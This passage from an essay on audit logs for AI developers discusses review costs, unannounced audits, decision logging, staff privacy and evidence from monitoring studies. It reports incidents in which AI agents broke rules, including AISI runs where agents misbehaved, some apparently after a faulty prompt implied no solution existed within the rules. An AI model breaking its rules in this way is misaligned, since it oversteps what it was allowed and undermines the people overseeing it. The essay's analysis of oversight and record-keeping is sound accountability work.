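Hashes and witnesses cost little, but reading the records can be very expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than US$500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of data for past incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. Much of this expense comes from not having read the records earlier. Reviewing risky runs as they happen also costs money, but it gives staff a chance to stop an attack. A laboratory can save money by applying lighter rules to an agent that only summarises public documents.

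An audit can fairly be called a ritual when the assessor repeats the same checks every year and the developer knows which files to prepare. Random samples and unannounced rehearsals make it harder for the developer to prepare. An assessor who never finds a fault should also test the checks themselves, for instance by asking a colleague to remove some entries from a copy of the log and seeing whether the checks reveal the gaps.

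A second worry is that staff who fear litigation will discuss anything awkward by phone. No log can prevent this, but a developer can require a log entry before a decision takes effect. For example, the release software can block a model until a manager signs an approval that gives the reasons and cites the test results. Managers can still settle the matter privately beforehand, but whoever signs has a strong reason to ask for an honest account of the tests.

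A log records the order of events but not their causes. AISI has the transcripts of its incident and still can't say for certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. But a complete set of runs lets investigators test explanations. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, which might explain why it broke them. Agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and misbehaved anyway, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI could establish this only because it had kept both sets of runs.

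The hardest objection to answer is that logs monitor staff, because a log that names decision-makers does. It can show, for example, that an engineer took 40 minutes to open an alert. It can also protect staff, since an engineer who warned of a problem can later prove it. To limit the intrusion, a developer can log decisions about models but not keystrokes or private messages, and forbid managers to use the log to set pay or rank staff. Employees should be able to read the entries about themselves and add a correction. Staff have to trust their employer to respect these limits, so an assessor should ask them privately whether managers do.

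### Whether records change conduct

There is little direct evidence that audit logs make AI developers behave better. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their practices in 2026. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties even before it fully understands an incident. But both companies already had transcripts of their agents' misconduct and began searching them only after the attack on Hugging Face became public. Public exposure seems to have changed their conduct more than record-keeping did, although the searches were possible only because the companies had kept the transcripts.

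Experiments in other fields have had mixed results on whether monitoring improves behavior. The economist Benjamin Olken studied road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Raising the chance of a government audit from about 4% to 100%, and telling villages in advance, reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. However, officials who expected an audit gave more jobs to their relatives. In Washington, DC, David Yokum and colleagues ran a trial with more than 2,000 police officers, about half of whom wore body cameras. The cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints from the public.

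The results may have differed because the villagers knew someone would check, while the officers may have expected nobody to watch most of the footage. Neither experiment involved AI laboratories, whose staff face different pressures. But if this explanation is right, a developer that expects an outsider to draw a random sample every quarter is more likely to change its behaviour than one that only stores more data.
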